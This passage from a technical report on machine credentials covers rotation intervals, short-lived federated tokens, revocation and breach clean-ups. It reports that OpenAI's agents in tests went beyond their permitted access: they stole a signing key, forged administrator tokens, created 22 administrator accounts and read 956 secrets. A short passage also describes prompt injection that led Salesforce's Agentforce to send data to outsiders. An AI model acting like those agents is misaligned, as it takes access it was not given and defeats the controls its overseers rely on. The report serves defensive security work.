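A simple calculation helps to choose an interval. Let p be the chance of an unnoticed theft in a year, h the harm from each day of the thief's access, f the chance that a replacement causes an outage, and c the cost of an outage. The expected annual cost is

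p × h × T/2 + f × c × 365/T

The first part grows with the interval and the second shrinks, and the total is lowest when

T = √(730 × f × c / (p × h))

Suppose p is 1%, a day of access costs $100,000 and an outage costs $1 million. If one manual replacement in 100 causes an outage, the best interval is about 85 days. If automation reduces that to one in 1,000, the best interval is about 27 days. These inputs are invented, and few companies could estimate their own confidently. But the formula shows why companies should automate replacement before shortening the schedule. A company that moves to monthly rotation while staff still replace keys by hand may lose more to outages than it saves on thefts.

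### The case against rotation

Sceptics of rotation can accept these calculations and still think companies should put their effort elsewhere. Scheduled rotation comes too late if a thief acts quickly, and it gives a new key to a thief who is still inside the system. Narrower permissions would limit the damage in both cases.

Faster detection also helps more than frequent rotation when a company already finds thefts within days. If the company rotates credentials every 90 days and discovers a theft after ten, the thief can use the stolen credential for 9.4 days on average. Rotating every 30 days reduces this to 8.3 days, whereas keeping the 90-day schedule and discovering the theft after five days reduces it to 4.9.

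This comparison depends on the company finding every theft. Suppose it finds nine out of ten thefts after ten days, and the tenth only after three years. Without rotation, the average thief has access for about 118 days, almost entirely because of that one theft. Rotating every 90 days cuts the average to 13 days. The previous section's measurements of leaked secrets suggest that cases that go unnoticed this long are common.

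The sceptics' best reply is that days of access are a poor measure of harm. A thief with a one-gigabit connection can copy a terabyte of model weights in a little over two hours. After that, it makes no difference whether the key lasts another day or another year. On this view, the average of 118 days exaggerates the benefit of rotation, because the worst loss may come within the first few hours.

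That reply is convincing for a key that protects one valuable file, but weaker for a key that gives access to something that keeps changing, such as email, source code or the checkpoints of a model still in training. Storm-0558 kept reading some mailboxes for at least six weeks, as new messages arrived. Ending a thief's unnoticed access to such a key after 45 days protects everything the company produces from then on.

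Scheduled rotation keeps the replacement procedure in working order, and none of these objections applies to that benefit. A company that has never replaced its main signing key doesn't know which services have an old copy of the public key in their settings, or how long their caches last. Scheduled rotation lets it find out while the old key is still valid, so it can reverse a mistake.

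## Short-lived credentials issued on demand

The platform that runs a program can sign a statement of the program's identity, so the program doesn't have to store and rotate a secret. The program exchanges that statement for a credential that lasts an hour or so, and repeats the exchange when it needs another. Engineers call this keyless authentication, although the platform still has a signing key.

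By the T/2 formula in the previous section, a thief who copies a one-hour credential at a random moment can use it for 30 minutes on average, compared with 45 days for a key replaced every 90 days. A thief who finds the one-hour credential in an old log or backup can't use it because it has already expired.

### One exchange between GitHub and AWS

OpenID Connect (OIDC) is a standard for tokens that identify a user or program to another organisation's systems. Many websites use it to let people log in with a Google or Microsoft account. Since 2021, GitHub has issued OIDC tokens to jobs in GitHub Actions, its service for running build and release pipelines.

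Suppose that an AI company's pipeline has to upload a finished program to storage at AWS. An administrator first registers GitHub with AWS as an issuer. The administrator then creates a role, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on for a limited time, and gives it a rule that determines which tokens AWS will accept. The example below uses the invented repository octo-repo from the instructions published by GitHub. Each run of the pipeline works as follows:

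1. GitHub starts the job and gives it a way to request identity tokens.
2. The job requests a token for the audience sts.amazonaws.com, AWS's token service. GitHub signs one with the subject "repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/octo-branch", which identifies the owner, the repository and the branch (the line of development) that the code came from.
3. The job sends this token and the name of the role to the token service. It needs no AWS credential to do so.
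4. The token service tests the signature with GitHub's public key, checks the expiry time, and compares the audience and subject with the role's rule.
5. If everything matches, the service returns temporary credentials. According to AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, they last one hour by default. A job can ask for as little as 15 minutes, and an administrator can allow up to 12 hours.

GitHub can fill in the subject because it started the job and can identify where the code came from. AWS can't observe this, so it relies on GitHub's signature. A stolen GitHub token is of little use. Datadog's *No keys attached* (2023) reports that the token lasts less than five minutes and stops working when the job finishes.

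### SPIFFE and checks on the machine

A company that runs its own clusters, perhaps across several clouds, can issue such identities itself. SPIFFE is an open standard for this, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes an agent on each machine and a central server that holds the signing keys and a register of programs.

SPIRE checks the machine first. On an AWS machine, the agent typically sends the server an identity document supplied by AWS, which the server verifies with AWS. The server then gives the agent its own identity and the registration entries for programs that may run on that machine. The agent obtains certificates for those programs in advance and caches them.

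A program needs no password or key to request its certificate. The agent uses the operating system to identify the process that made the request, then looks up that process's properties, such as its user ID or Kubernetes service account. It returns a certificate only if those properties match an entry in the register.

An entry for the weights-reader job from the first section could require the job to run on a machine in the training cluster and under the weights-reader service account. If the entry required only a particular user ID, any program running under that ID on one of those machines could get the job's identity.

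Both designs depend on a layer beneath the program, which is the service that starts the job for GitHub, and the cloud provider and operating system for SPIRE. An intruder who controls a machine's operating system could make one process look like another and collect the certificates of every program registered there. The intruder could not get certificates for programs on other machines this way, because the server never sends that machine's agent the entries for those programs.

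### Tying a token to a key

The first section mentioned proof of possession, which makes a copied token useless without the matching private key. Two standards provide it.

In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, usually only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. The issuer can put a hash of the client's certificate in the token. The receiving service then rejects the token if it arrives over a connection that uses a different client certificate.

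IETF's *RFC 9449* (2023) defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which puts the proof that the client holds its private key in each request instead of in the connection. The token contains a hash of the client's public key. For every request, the client signs a new statement covering the type of request, the address and a hash of the token. NHIMG's *DPoP sender constrained tokens change the OAuth theft model* recommends mutual TLS where a company controls the connection and manages the certificates, especially between servers. DPoP suits clients without certificates of their own. The social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorised request, according to WorkOS, which sells login software.

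Both methods fail if the private key is in a file next to the token, because a thief can copy the two together. Storing the key in hardware, or in software that doesn't allow export, prevents the copying, but an intruder on the machine can still use the key, as with an issuer's signing key.

AWS's temporary credentials have the first of these weaknesses. The token service returns three strings, including the secret that programs use to sign their requests to AWS, and someone who copies all three can use them elsewhere. Customers can add rules that accept requests only from known accounts or networks. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found such rules at 55% of the AWS customers it examined, up from 40% in 2025. Most of the rules protected individual resources, and only 2.3% of customers set them through organisation-wide policies.

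### Intruders who stay on the machine

Short lifetimes, like frequent rotation, do little against an intruder who controls the machine and can collect each new credential. For example, OpenAI's agents captured temporary machine credentials at Hugging Face.

In 2025 a group known as UNC4899, which Google links to North Korea with moderate confidence, stole several million dollars from a cryptocurrency company. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes how the group changed the company's pipeline software to write service account tokens to its logs. The group used one token, which belonged to a highly privileged account, to enter a sensitive pod and install a backdoor there, partly to get around the token's expiry. It then moved to a pod that handled customer data and found a static database password in that pod's settings. It used the password to reset the logins of several valuable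 accounts and withdraw the money.

Defenders of short lifetimes can reply that the group had to keep a backdoor running, which gave the company something to find and remove. An intruder who leaves with a one-hour credential loses access within the hour, whereas a static password works until someone revokes it. If the database had accepted only short-lived credentials, the group could probably have requested one from the same pod, but it would have had to return there for each new one, and the company could have shut the pod down. This benefit depends on the company detecting the intruder, so short lifetimes work best with monitoring and narrow permissions.

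### Rules that let in strangers

Federation moves control over access to the issuer and to the rules that match identities to roles. A bad rule can do as much damage as a stolen issuer key, which an earlier section covered.

GitHub signs tokens for all its customers under a single issuer address. A valid signature therefore shows only that a job ran on GitHub, and anyone can open a GitHub account. If a role's rule checks the issuer and audience but not the subject, a job from any repository on GitHub can use the role.

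In 2023 Datadog collected more than 500 role names from public code and tried to use each one with a token from an unrelated repository. This worked for some of them, but Datadog doesn't say how many. Tinder's *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations* describes letting unrelated repositories use a role as a common mistake.

One open role belonged to the UK's Government Digital Service. Its engineers had written a correct subject check, but they put it and the audience check under separate headings with the same name. Terraform, the tool that turned their code into AWS settings, kept only the second heading and silently dropped the subject check, so anyone with a GitHub account could have read or changed the government's backup copies of private code. The engineers corrected the rule within 26 hours of Datadog's report and found no sign of misuse in their logs.

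Since June 2025, AWS has refused to create roles with this flaw. *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* lists the issuers covered, including GitHub, GitLab and Terraform Cloud. AWS doesn't check existing rules until someone edits them, so roles created before the change may still have the flaw.

#### Abandoned names

A correct rule can become unsafe if a company deletes its GitHub account, because someone else can later register the name, recreate the repository and get tokens with the same subject. Skverer (2026), in *Sub:jugation*, looked for this problem in the cloud accounts of customers of Astrix Security, which sells protection for machine identities. Of the GitHub names that the customers' roles trusted, 14% in AWS and 24% in Azure were available to register.

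An outsider would also need to know which role trusted the abandoned name. Skverer searched public code and found about 10,000 pipelines that used OIDC to reach a major cloud. Just over 13% of them showed the cloud identity in plain text. About 60 relevant names disappeared each month, so Skverer estimates that around eight cloud identities a month become available to strangers. The estimate assumes that owners of abandoned projects expose these details as often as everyone else, and that the roles still exist.

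According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, the token's subject includes permanent numbers for the owner and the repository if the repository was created after 15 July 2026. Someone who takes over an old name after that date gets different numbers, so a rule with the old subject will reject their token. Repositories created earlier keep the old format unless their owners switch, so someone who had already taken over a name by that date can presumably still use it to match the old rule.

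The remedy also works only for rules that check the subject. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with deployment pipelines* recommends a condition on the owner's name, a separate token field that still contains no number. A condition on the owner's permanent number, which GitHub supplies in another field, would be safer.

#### A role with too much power

UNC6426, another group that Google tracks, got past a trust rule without needing a flaw in its subject check. In August 2025, attackers slipped malware into Nx, a popular set of JavaScript development tools. At one company, an employee's code editor installed the malware during an update, and it stole the employee's GitHub token. Two days later, UNC6426 used a tool that plants malicious pipelines to extract a GitHub service account's credentials. On the third day, it used that account to request temporary AWS credentials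 through the company's OIDC arrangement.

The group obtained a role that could create other roles, and used it to make itself an administrator. It copied stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and published the company's private code. According to Google Cloud, the group went from the stolen token to full administrator rights in less than 72 hours.

The company still needed to protect its GitHub credentials after removing AWS keys from the pipeline, because anyone who could change the pipeline could use its identity. It could have restricted the pipeline's AWS role to a protected branch where changes needed a colleague's approval, and denied that role permission to create administrators.

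Rules are still easier to manage than scattered keys, because an administrator can list them all, test them automatically and correct a bad one without distributing a new secret to any program. A company can also rely less on each rule by using its own issuer address. GitHub has offered this option to enterprise customers since 2022, and with it even a carelessly written rule admits only jobs from that enterprise.

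### When the issuer is down

Unlike a program with a static key, a program with a one-hour credential can stop working while the identity provider is offline, because it soon needs a new credential. The March 2021 outage described in the previous section began in Microsoft's identity provider and stopped applications around the world, even though customers' own systems were working.

The effect of an outage in the issuing service depends on how long credentials last and when programs renew them. If credentials last an hour and programs renew them just before they expire, at times spread evenly over the hour, a 45-minute outage stops 45/60 of the programs. If programs renew halfway through the hour, their credentials have 30 to 60 minutes left when the outage starts. Only those with less than 45 minutes left expire, so the outage stops 15/30 of the programs. The table extends the calculation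 to 12-hour credentials.

| Lifetime and renewal | Programs stopped by a 45-minute outage | Programs stopped by a two-hour outage | Average time left on a copied credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, renewed at expiry | 75% | 100% | 30 minutes |
| 1 hour, renewed halfway | 50% | 100% | 45 minutes |
| 12 hours, renewed at expiry | 6% | 17% | 6 hours |
| 12 hours, renewed halfway | None | None | 9 hours |

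A company therefore has to choose between surviving longer outages and giving thieves less time to use stolen credentials. It might accept a 12-hour credential for a training job that can only read one dataset, but insist on a one-hour credential for an administrator. Early renewal is worthwhile in both cases because it takes the defender little effort.

These figures cover only programs that are already running. A program that starts during the outage can't get its first credential, which is a serious problem when a company is trying to restart its systems. SPIRE reduces the problem because its agents hold certificates in advance and can supply them without the server until they expire. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* gives a single global address as the default for the token service, but customers can use regional copies instead. Neither measure helps when the issuer signs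 bad tokens or publishes the wrong keys everywhere at once.

### How far adoption has come

The best recent figures come from Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and security software and collected data from thousands of its own customers. For its November 2026 edition, it examined how organisations that use GitHub Actions log in to each cloud.

| Cloud | Only keyless | Keyless and long-lived keys | Only long-lived keys |
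|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

The share of organisations using AWS that rely only on keyless login rose from 37% in 2024 to 45% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. Datadog took these figures from activity logs, which are better evidence than survey answers. But because it counted organisations, a company with one old key among 100 keyless pipelines counts as using both methods. Datadog's customers pay for monitoring, so they are probably also more careful than average.

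Old keys have not disappeared at the same pace. Among AWS users with an active key, the share whose key was over three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. For Google Cloud service accounts, it rose from about 17% to 29%, while for applications in Microsoft's Entra ID it fell from a peak of 17% in 2024 to about 13%. Because 43% of the AWS users had keys less than a year old, a slowdown in creating new keys could explain only part of the rising share of old ones.

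Cloud AI services have added another kind of long-lived key. Nearly half of the organisations using Google's Gemini models through its cloud had long-lived Gemini API keys, compared with 17% of those using Amazon's Bedrock. Azure creates such keys by default with each AI resource, and 97% of organisations left that setting unchanged. All three clouds also offer short-lived credentials, so the differences probably come more from defaults and convenience than from technical need.

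### Credentials for AI agents

A company can give an AI agent a workload identity, as it can any other program. But an agent often acts for a particular person, and a workload identity doesn't record who that person is. If an agent has broad permissions of its own, an employee might use it to read files that the employee couldn't open directly.

One proposal is a token that identifies both the user and the agent. A service could then allow only what both are permitted to do, and its logs would show which agent acted for which user. Okta, which sells identity software, offers a version called Cross App Access. The identity provider signs a statement that the agent may act for the user at a second application, and that application issues its own token in exchange. Cross App Access currently works where one identity provider serves all the applications. Okta describes access between separate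 companies as an open problem.

Hundreds of companies had given Salesloft's Drift chat agent tokens for their customer records at Salesforce. In August 2025, thieves who had obtained these tokens copied data from more than 700 organisations over about ten days. Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August, but according to Okta, Cloudflare did not learn of the theft until 23 August. The records stolen from Cloudflare included 104 of its API tokens. Okta and others are developing standard signals that would let one company immediately alert another's systems when a token is no longer safe.

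Okta also proposes limits attached to a token, such as read-only access. These would help against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions. A tricked agent uses its own valid credentials, so a short lifetime offers little protection. Researchers found that such text in customer records could make Salesforce's Agentforce send data to outsiders. Salesforce responded by restricting the addresses its agents can send output to, which limits the damage even if an injection succeeds.

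### The long-lived keys that remain

Issuing credentials on demand reduces the number of long-lived secrets but can't eliminate them. The issuer needs a signing key, and verifiers need a stable root to check it against. SPIRE's server signs its own root certificate by default, although a company can place the server under an existing certificate authority.

Administrators also need access when the identity provider fails. A recovery account can't depend on the system it is meant to repair, so it usually has a long-lived credential with broad permissions. A company can keep that credential offline and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses it.

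Some suppliers accept only a static API key. A company can keep such a key in one gateway and have its programs log in to the gateway with short-lived credentials. The key then exists in one place instead of dozens, and the gateway can limit what each program requests. After a break-in at the gateway, the company would still have to ask the supplier to revoke the key.

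## Revocation and replacement after a theft

To revoke a stolen credential, its owner has to make every system that accepts it reject it. If those systems check a central record on each request, the owner only has to change that record. If they rely on information they already hold, the owner has to update each system or wait for the credential to expire. The thief may also have used the credential to create others, which keep working after the original is revoked or expires.

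### Deleting an API key

API keys are usually the easiest credentials to revoke. The provider looks up each key in its own database, so a deleted key stops working once the change reaches all the provider's servers, normally within seconds or minutes.

Deleting a stolen key doesn't necessarily end the thief's access. Some services let a program exchange its key for a session token, which servers check by its signature, so the token can keep working after the key is deleted. A thief with an administrator's key could also have created a second key or a new user.

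Judging by the leaked AWS keys, some owners install a new key and never delete the old one. Their programs run equally well whether or not the old key still exists, so nothing prompts them to check.

### Revoking a certificate

A certificate authority can revoke a certificate only by announcing that it is no longer valid, and the announcement has no effect on programs that don't check for it.

In the older method, the authority signs a revocation list, which gives the serial number of each revoked certificate, the time of revocation and sometimes the reason. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues) reports that programs typically download these lists only every few hours or days. A browser that relies on a list will accept a revoked certificate until it downloads a version that includes it.

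In a status check, the browser requests the status of one certificate from the authority and receives a signed answer. This slows the connection and reveals to the authority which site the user is visiting. Browsers have also generally accepted the certificate when no answer arrived, because otherwise a fault at the authority would block all its customers' sites. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* explains that a thief who impersonates a website usually has to intercept the victim's connection, and can then also block the status check.

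A website can instead fetch the signed answer itself and send it with its certificate, which engineers call stapling. This solves the speed and privacy problems, but an impostor can leave the answer out.

#### How browsers have changed

In 2014 Chrome by default checked the revocation status only of certificates whose owners had passed extra identity checks. For the rest it used a list that Google compiled from certificate authorities' own lists, and Netcraft notes that Google's list covered only the revocations it considered most important. Skipping the check mattered because authorities had revoked 8% of the certificates that servers were presenting, according to a 2015 follow-up study summarised by Northeastern University.

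Since then the industry has largely moved away from individual status checks. The CA/Browser Forum's rules now require authorities to publish revocation lists, but the status service is optional. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, shut its service down in August 2025. That year Firefox began downloading a compressed summary of nearly all revoked public certificates. It checks this summary on the user's computer, so an impostor has no request to block. The cut in certificate lifetimes to 47 days, described earlier, will also limit the harm when a browser misses a revocation.

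Software other than browsers often doesn't check revocation lists or status services unless an administrator configures it to, so a company with an internal certificate authority can't assume that its own services will detect a revoked certificate.

### Cancelling one signed token

The storage service in the training cluster checks tokens without contacting the issuer. Suppose that at 10:20 the company learns that someone has copied the weights-reader token, which expires at 11:00. It can shorten the remaining 40 minutes only by changing something that the storage service consults:

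- The company can send the service a list of refused token identifiers, including 4c19e7. Each entry can go once its token has expired, so with one-hour tokens the list stays short.
- It can tell the service to refuse every weights-reader token issued before 10:20. The genuine job then requests a new one. This helps when nobody knows which token the thief copied.
- It can remove the weights-reader account's permission to read files, which stops the genuine job too.

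If the storage service supports none of these, the thief keeps access until 11:00.

Revoking tokens by identifier, time of issue or service account would not stop someone who has the signing key, because they can sign new tokens with a different identifier, a later time of issue or another service account. If the key is stolen, the company has to make every verifier reject it.

### Withdrawing a public key

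Suppose the cluster removes key-2026-11 from its published list at 10:00. If each verifier refreshes its stored copy once a day, and the refresh times are spread evenly, three-quarters of the verifiers will still accept forged tokens at 16:00.

The thief needs only one. If 40 services trust the issuer, the chance that at least one still accepts the key after 23 hours is

1 − (23/24)⁴⁰ ≈ 82%

Operators can avoid the wait by clearing the stored copy at each service, if they know which services have one. Microsoft had to do this in 2023 after it revoked the key that Storm-0558 had stolen. Operators also need to edit any service settings that contain the key.

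Verifiers could refresh the list every five minutes instead, but they would depend more on the issuer being online. If the issuer went down, each verifier would have to choose between trusting an out-of-date list and rejecting everyone.

### The order of work after a signing-key theft

If someone steals the training cluster's signing key, the order of the company's response matters, because a step taken too early can give the thief a new credential.

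1. Save the logs and settle on the earliest date when the theft could have happened.
2. Create a new signing key on a clean machine. An intruder who still controls the old signing server could copy a new key made there.
3. Withdraw the old public key, clear the stored copies and start signing with the new key. There is no overlap, so every program loses access until it obtains a new token.
4. Replace the passwords, API keys and other secrets that a forged token could have opened. Before step 3, the thief could have read the replacements as well.
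5. Search for accounts, keys and tokens that the thief created.
6. Test that every service rejects the old key.
7. Keep watching for attempts to use it. Each one comes from the thief or from a program that somebody forgot.

The search in step 5 has to cover more than user accounts, because a thief could also have added an API key, a role, a scheduled job or a rule that trusts an outside issuer. The company can start with logs of new accounts and permissions, but it should also compare what exists now with what its staff approved, because a forged token can make the thief's changes look like an administrator's.

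For step 6, engineers can sign a few test tokens with the old key before destroying it. The tokens should belong to an account with no permissions, in case someone steals them. Each service should reject the tokens because of their signature. A rejection for lack of permission would mean that the service still trusts the key.

Responders disagree about when to begin step 3. Once a credential is revoked, the thief can see that the company has discovered the theft and may switch to a spare account that nobody has found, so some responders prefer to watch quietly until they can close every way in at once. Waiting can make sense for a stolen token with narrow permissions, but with a stolen signing key, every service account stays open to the thief while responders wait, and the issuer has no record of what the thief signs.

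#### OpenAI's package server

The search for new accounts was a large part of OpenAI's clean-up in July 2026. The package server that its agents had broken through has its own token-signing key, and OpenAI dates the theft of this key to 08:46 UTC on 13 July. The agents used it to forge an administrator token, and half an hour later they were listing the server's users and permissions.

On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test found the key, along with code for forging tokens, in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read without logging in. They signed a new administrator token, and the server accepted it. Because the agents could make new administrator credentials at any time, they did not need to keep a program running on the server. A search for malicious software could therefore have found nothing while the key still worked.

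OpenAI didn't know about the theft until it investigated an alert on 19 July, so this is mainly evidence about detection, not about a failed attempt to replace the key. Its responders had rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July after an earlier break-in and revoked the agents' credentials, but that was a week before the agents took the key.

In the first hours of 20 July, the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, one of them only eight hours old. Removing the accounts would have achieved little while the key still worked. OpenAI also began to rebuild the whole cluster. More secrets were at risk by then, because on 19 July the agents had used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from another system.

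### The chance of missing one

A thief who has copied many credentials needs only one that still works, whereas the company has to replace them all. If the company misses each of n exposed credentials with chance m, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

For 5,000 credentials and m = 0.1%, the chance of missing at least one is 99.3%, and the company misses five on average. The table applies the formula to the 136 stored values in one secret object at Hugging Face, the 956 secrets at OpenAI, and 5,000 credentials, roughly the number in production at the internet company Cloudflare.

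| Exposed credentials | 1% missed | 0.1% missed | 0.01% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | 74.5% | 12.7% | 1.4% |
| 956 | Over 99.9% | 61.6% | 9.1% |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% | 39.3% |

To bring the chance of missing at least one of 5,000 credentials below 5%, the company could miss no more than about one in 100,000 on average, a rate people can't achieve by working through a spreadsheet, however carefully.

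Missed credentials tend to cluster, because a team that forgets an old server forgets all the keys on it. A perfect result is therefore somewhat more likely than the table shows. A surviving credential does harm only if the thief finds out that it works and it opens something useful, but a program can try thousands of stolen keys very quickly.

### Cloudflare after the 2023 Okta breach

On 18 October 2023, Cloudflare learned that someone had stolen some of its credentials in a breach of Okta, its identity provider. It tried to replace all of them but missed four out of thousands, according to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Cloudflare executives Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 9,000, Cloudflare missed between 0.04% and 0.2%, so 0.1% is a realistic value for m.

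The four credentials were a token for remote access and three service accounts. One account had administrator rights over Jira, Cloudflare's work-tracking system, and another could read source code. Staff had not revoked or replaced the credentials because they mistakenly believed nobody used them. Even if they had been right, that was a poor reason to keep them, because revoking an unused credential breaks nothing.

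The intruders, probably government hackers, began testing the credentials on 14 November, almost four weeks after the Okta breach. On 16 November they used the Jira administrator account to create a user that looked like an ordinary employee, to keep their access if Cloudflare disabled the service account. On 22 November they installed a remote-control tool on the server. They also read tickets about replacing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to that breach.

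An automated alert reached Cloudflare's security team at 16:00 on 23 November, after the intruder had added the service account to an administrators' group. The team disabled that account 35 minutes later. It took another 48 minutes to find and disable the fake employee account, and the remote-control tool stayed on the server until the next day. The intruder was last active at 10:44 on 24 November, nearly 19 hours after the alert. Disabling only the service account would not have removed the intruder.

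Cloudflare found no sign that the intruder had reached customer data or its global network. The intruder had viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 of them to the compromised server.

After the break-in, Cloudflare replaced all of its production credentials, more than 5,000, whether or not it had evidence that they had been stolen. Staff looked for unfamiliar accounts and for secrets in tickets and source code, examined 4,893 systems, and reinstalled every machine in the global network. The work occupied much of the technical staff until 5 January. CrowdStrike, a security firm that investigated separately, found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

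### Trivy and LiteLLM in March 2026

Trivy is a free tool that scans software for security flaws. Many companies run it in their build pipelines, where it can often reach the pipeline's secrets. In late February 2026, attackers stole a privileged access token from Trivy's own build pipeline. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced credentials.

On 19 March, attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a version of Trivy that stole secrets from the machines running it. They also altered 76 of the 77 published versions of a component that runs Trivy inside GitHub pipelines. The project's team removed the malicious files within hours. On 22 March, the attackers returned, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

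Two sources explain the failed replacement differently. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes it as "not fully comprehensive", which suggests that some stolen credentials were never replaced. The project's security advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), attributes the failure to timing. The team did not revoke all the credentials at once, and the replacement took a few days, so the attackers could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets as they appeared.

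A better inventory would help a company find credentials it had failed to replace, but it would not stop a thief from reading the new ones. Suppose a company replaces 100 secrets over three days, and the last is a token that can read the others. A thief with that token can read all 99 replacements before the company revokes it. If the company revokes the token first, the thief gets none of them.

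According to the advisory, the staggered replacement could have let the attackers keep access. Trend Micro, a security company, calls it decisive, which the advisory doesn't establish. Robert, in *Trivy act IV Aqua Security response*, complains that Aqua never disclosed how many credentials it had failed to replace, or why. Revoking some of the stolen credentials still left the attackers with fewer, but Robert argues that a botched replacement is worse than none, because for 18 days Trivy's users believed that Aqua had contained the attack. That false assurance did real harm, but Aqua caused it by announcing success without checking it.

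#### The theft from LiteLLM

LiteLLM, a widely used model gateway, ran Trivy in its build pipeline. On 24 March someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. They were available for about 40 minutes and collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets from the machines that installed them. LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy and used stolen credentials to publish the packages (*Security Update*, 2026).

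More than four days passed between the removal of the malicious Trivy component and the upload. If LiteLLM had replaced its publishing credentials in that time, the upload would probably have failed, but LiteLLM would first have had to realise that its pipeline had run a malicious version. After the upload, LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, appointed new maintainers and built a new release pipeline.

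The stolen data surfaced months later. The threat intelligence company SOCRadar describes an August 2026 analysis showing that the thieves had collected it over five days, beginning with Trivy, and not only during LiteLLM's 40 minutes. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that one archive held 433,909 files linked to 2,488 business domains. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the thefts may have exposed 434,000 build pipelines. That estimate may count files instead of pipelines, because it nearly matches the number of files, and only 118,829 of those were copies of data from build machines.

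TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys nearly five months after the attack and found that they still worked, although the affected organisation insisted that it had replaced them. Both claims could be true if its staff had created new keys without deleting the old ones. Beaumont's test doesn't show how common the problem was.

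### Certificates after Heartbleed

The best measurement of how owners respond to exposed keys is from 2014. On 7 April that year, developers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites used to encrypt connections. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including its private key, without leaving an entry in its logs. Owners of affected sites had to update OpenSSL, obtain a certificate for a new private key and revoke the old certificate.

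Zhang and colleagues studied 628,692 valid certificates from 166,124 of the million most popular websites. They used roughly weekly scans of the internet from October 2013 to late April 2014, and tested servers for signs that they had once run the flawed software. The table shows the situation about three weeks after the announcement.

| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| Certificates whose keys the flaw could have exposed | 107,712 |
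| Share of these that owners had reissued | 26.7% |
| Share of these that owners had revoked | Under 13% |
| Reissues that the researchers attribute to Heartbleed | 36,781 |
| Share of these reissues where the owner revoked the old certificate | 40% |
| Share of these reissues that kept the same private key | 4.1% |

As with a routine renewal, reissuing a certificate with the same private key gives no protection against someone who has copied the key. The 4.1% figure is uncertain because the researchers counted 912 such certificates, which is only 2.5% of 36,781. They presumably calculated the percentage from a smaller group. Netcraft, which surveys websites, found a similar problem in separate data. Its *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* reports that 7% of affected sites had kept the old key, and only 14% had obtained a new certificate, changed the key and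 revoked the old certificate.

The delays came from people rather than from slow publication of revocation lists. Revocations fell every weekend, even just after the announcement, while 95% of the certificate authorities' lists were less than a day old when the researchers downloaded them. Owners who reissued a certificate without revoking the old one may have thought that reissuing was enough, as can happen when someone replaces an API key but never deletes the old one. A fifth of these unrevoked certificates were valid for at least two more years.

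These owners were responding to a possible theft. Another research team searched old records of internet traffic and found no evidence that anyone had exploited Heartbleed before the announcement, so some owners may have judged the risk too small to act on. A company that knows a thief has its key would probably act faster. Many websites have also automated certificate renewal since 2014, which makes replacement easier but doesn't revoke the old certificate.

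### What the better responses had in common

Few organisations have published enough detail to compare their responses, and those that did chose what to include. Cloudflare's work after November 2023 and OpenAI's clean-up in July 2026 come closest to successes, since neither company has reported that the intruder came back by the same route. Both companies searched for accounts the intruder had made, rebuilt machines and hired CrowdStrike, but two cases are too few to show which of these measures mattered.

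The failures show why credentials need owners as well as an inventory. Cloudflare could not have replaced more than 5,000 credentials without some kind of inventory, but a list wasn't enough in October, when its staff wrongly thought that four credentials were unused. An owner for each credential could have checked when a program had last used it, or turned it off.

The accounts from Cloudflare, Aqua, LiteLLM and OpenAI don't describe giving every credential an owner or testing that the old ones had stopped working, so the case for both measures rests on what went wrong without them. Trying to log in with each old credential would have revealed the four that still worked at Cloudflare before the intruder tried them. It would also have revealed the working keys that Beaumont found.

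The completeness formula can be used to estimate how much such a test would help. If a company has 5,000 exposed credentials and a 0.1% chance of missing each one, a test that catches 95% of the misses lowers the chance that at least one credential remains valid from 99.3% to 22%. If nine-tenths of the credentials had also been short-lived and expired on their own, only 500 would need replacing, and the chance would be about 2.5%.

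## Multi-person approval of powerful credentials

Multi-person approval prevents anyone from issuing a powerful credential alone, including a thief who has taken over one person's account. A company might require a second engineer's approval before anyone creates an administrator's token, adds an outside issuer to a trust rule, or uses the root key of its certificate authority.

Approval governs issuance and cannot stop someone who has copied a key from using it. Storm-0558 signed its tokens with a copy of Microsoft's key, so an approval step at Microsoft would never have received a request to refuse.

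People cannot approve every credential. If 1,000 programs each renew a one-hour token at expiry, the issuer signs 24,000 tokens a day. People can approve only the rules that determine which programs get tokens, along with the few credentials that can change those rules.

### Approvals, split keys and threshold signing

Security policies use terms such as "dual control" for three arrangements that stop different thefts.

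With two-person approval, a signing system holds the whole key and signs with it only after two authorised people approve. Only the system's software enforces this rule, so an intruder who controls that software, or an administrator who can change its settings, can sign without anyone's approval.

With a split key, several people each hold a part, and a set number of them must combine their parts to recover the key. One stolen part is useless on its own. But the whole key exists on one computer while the holders are using it, and an intruder on that computer can copy it.

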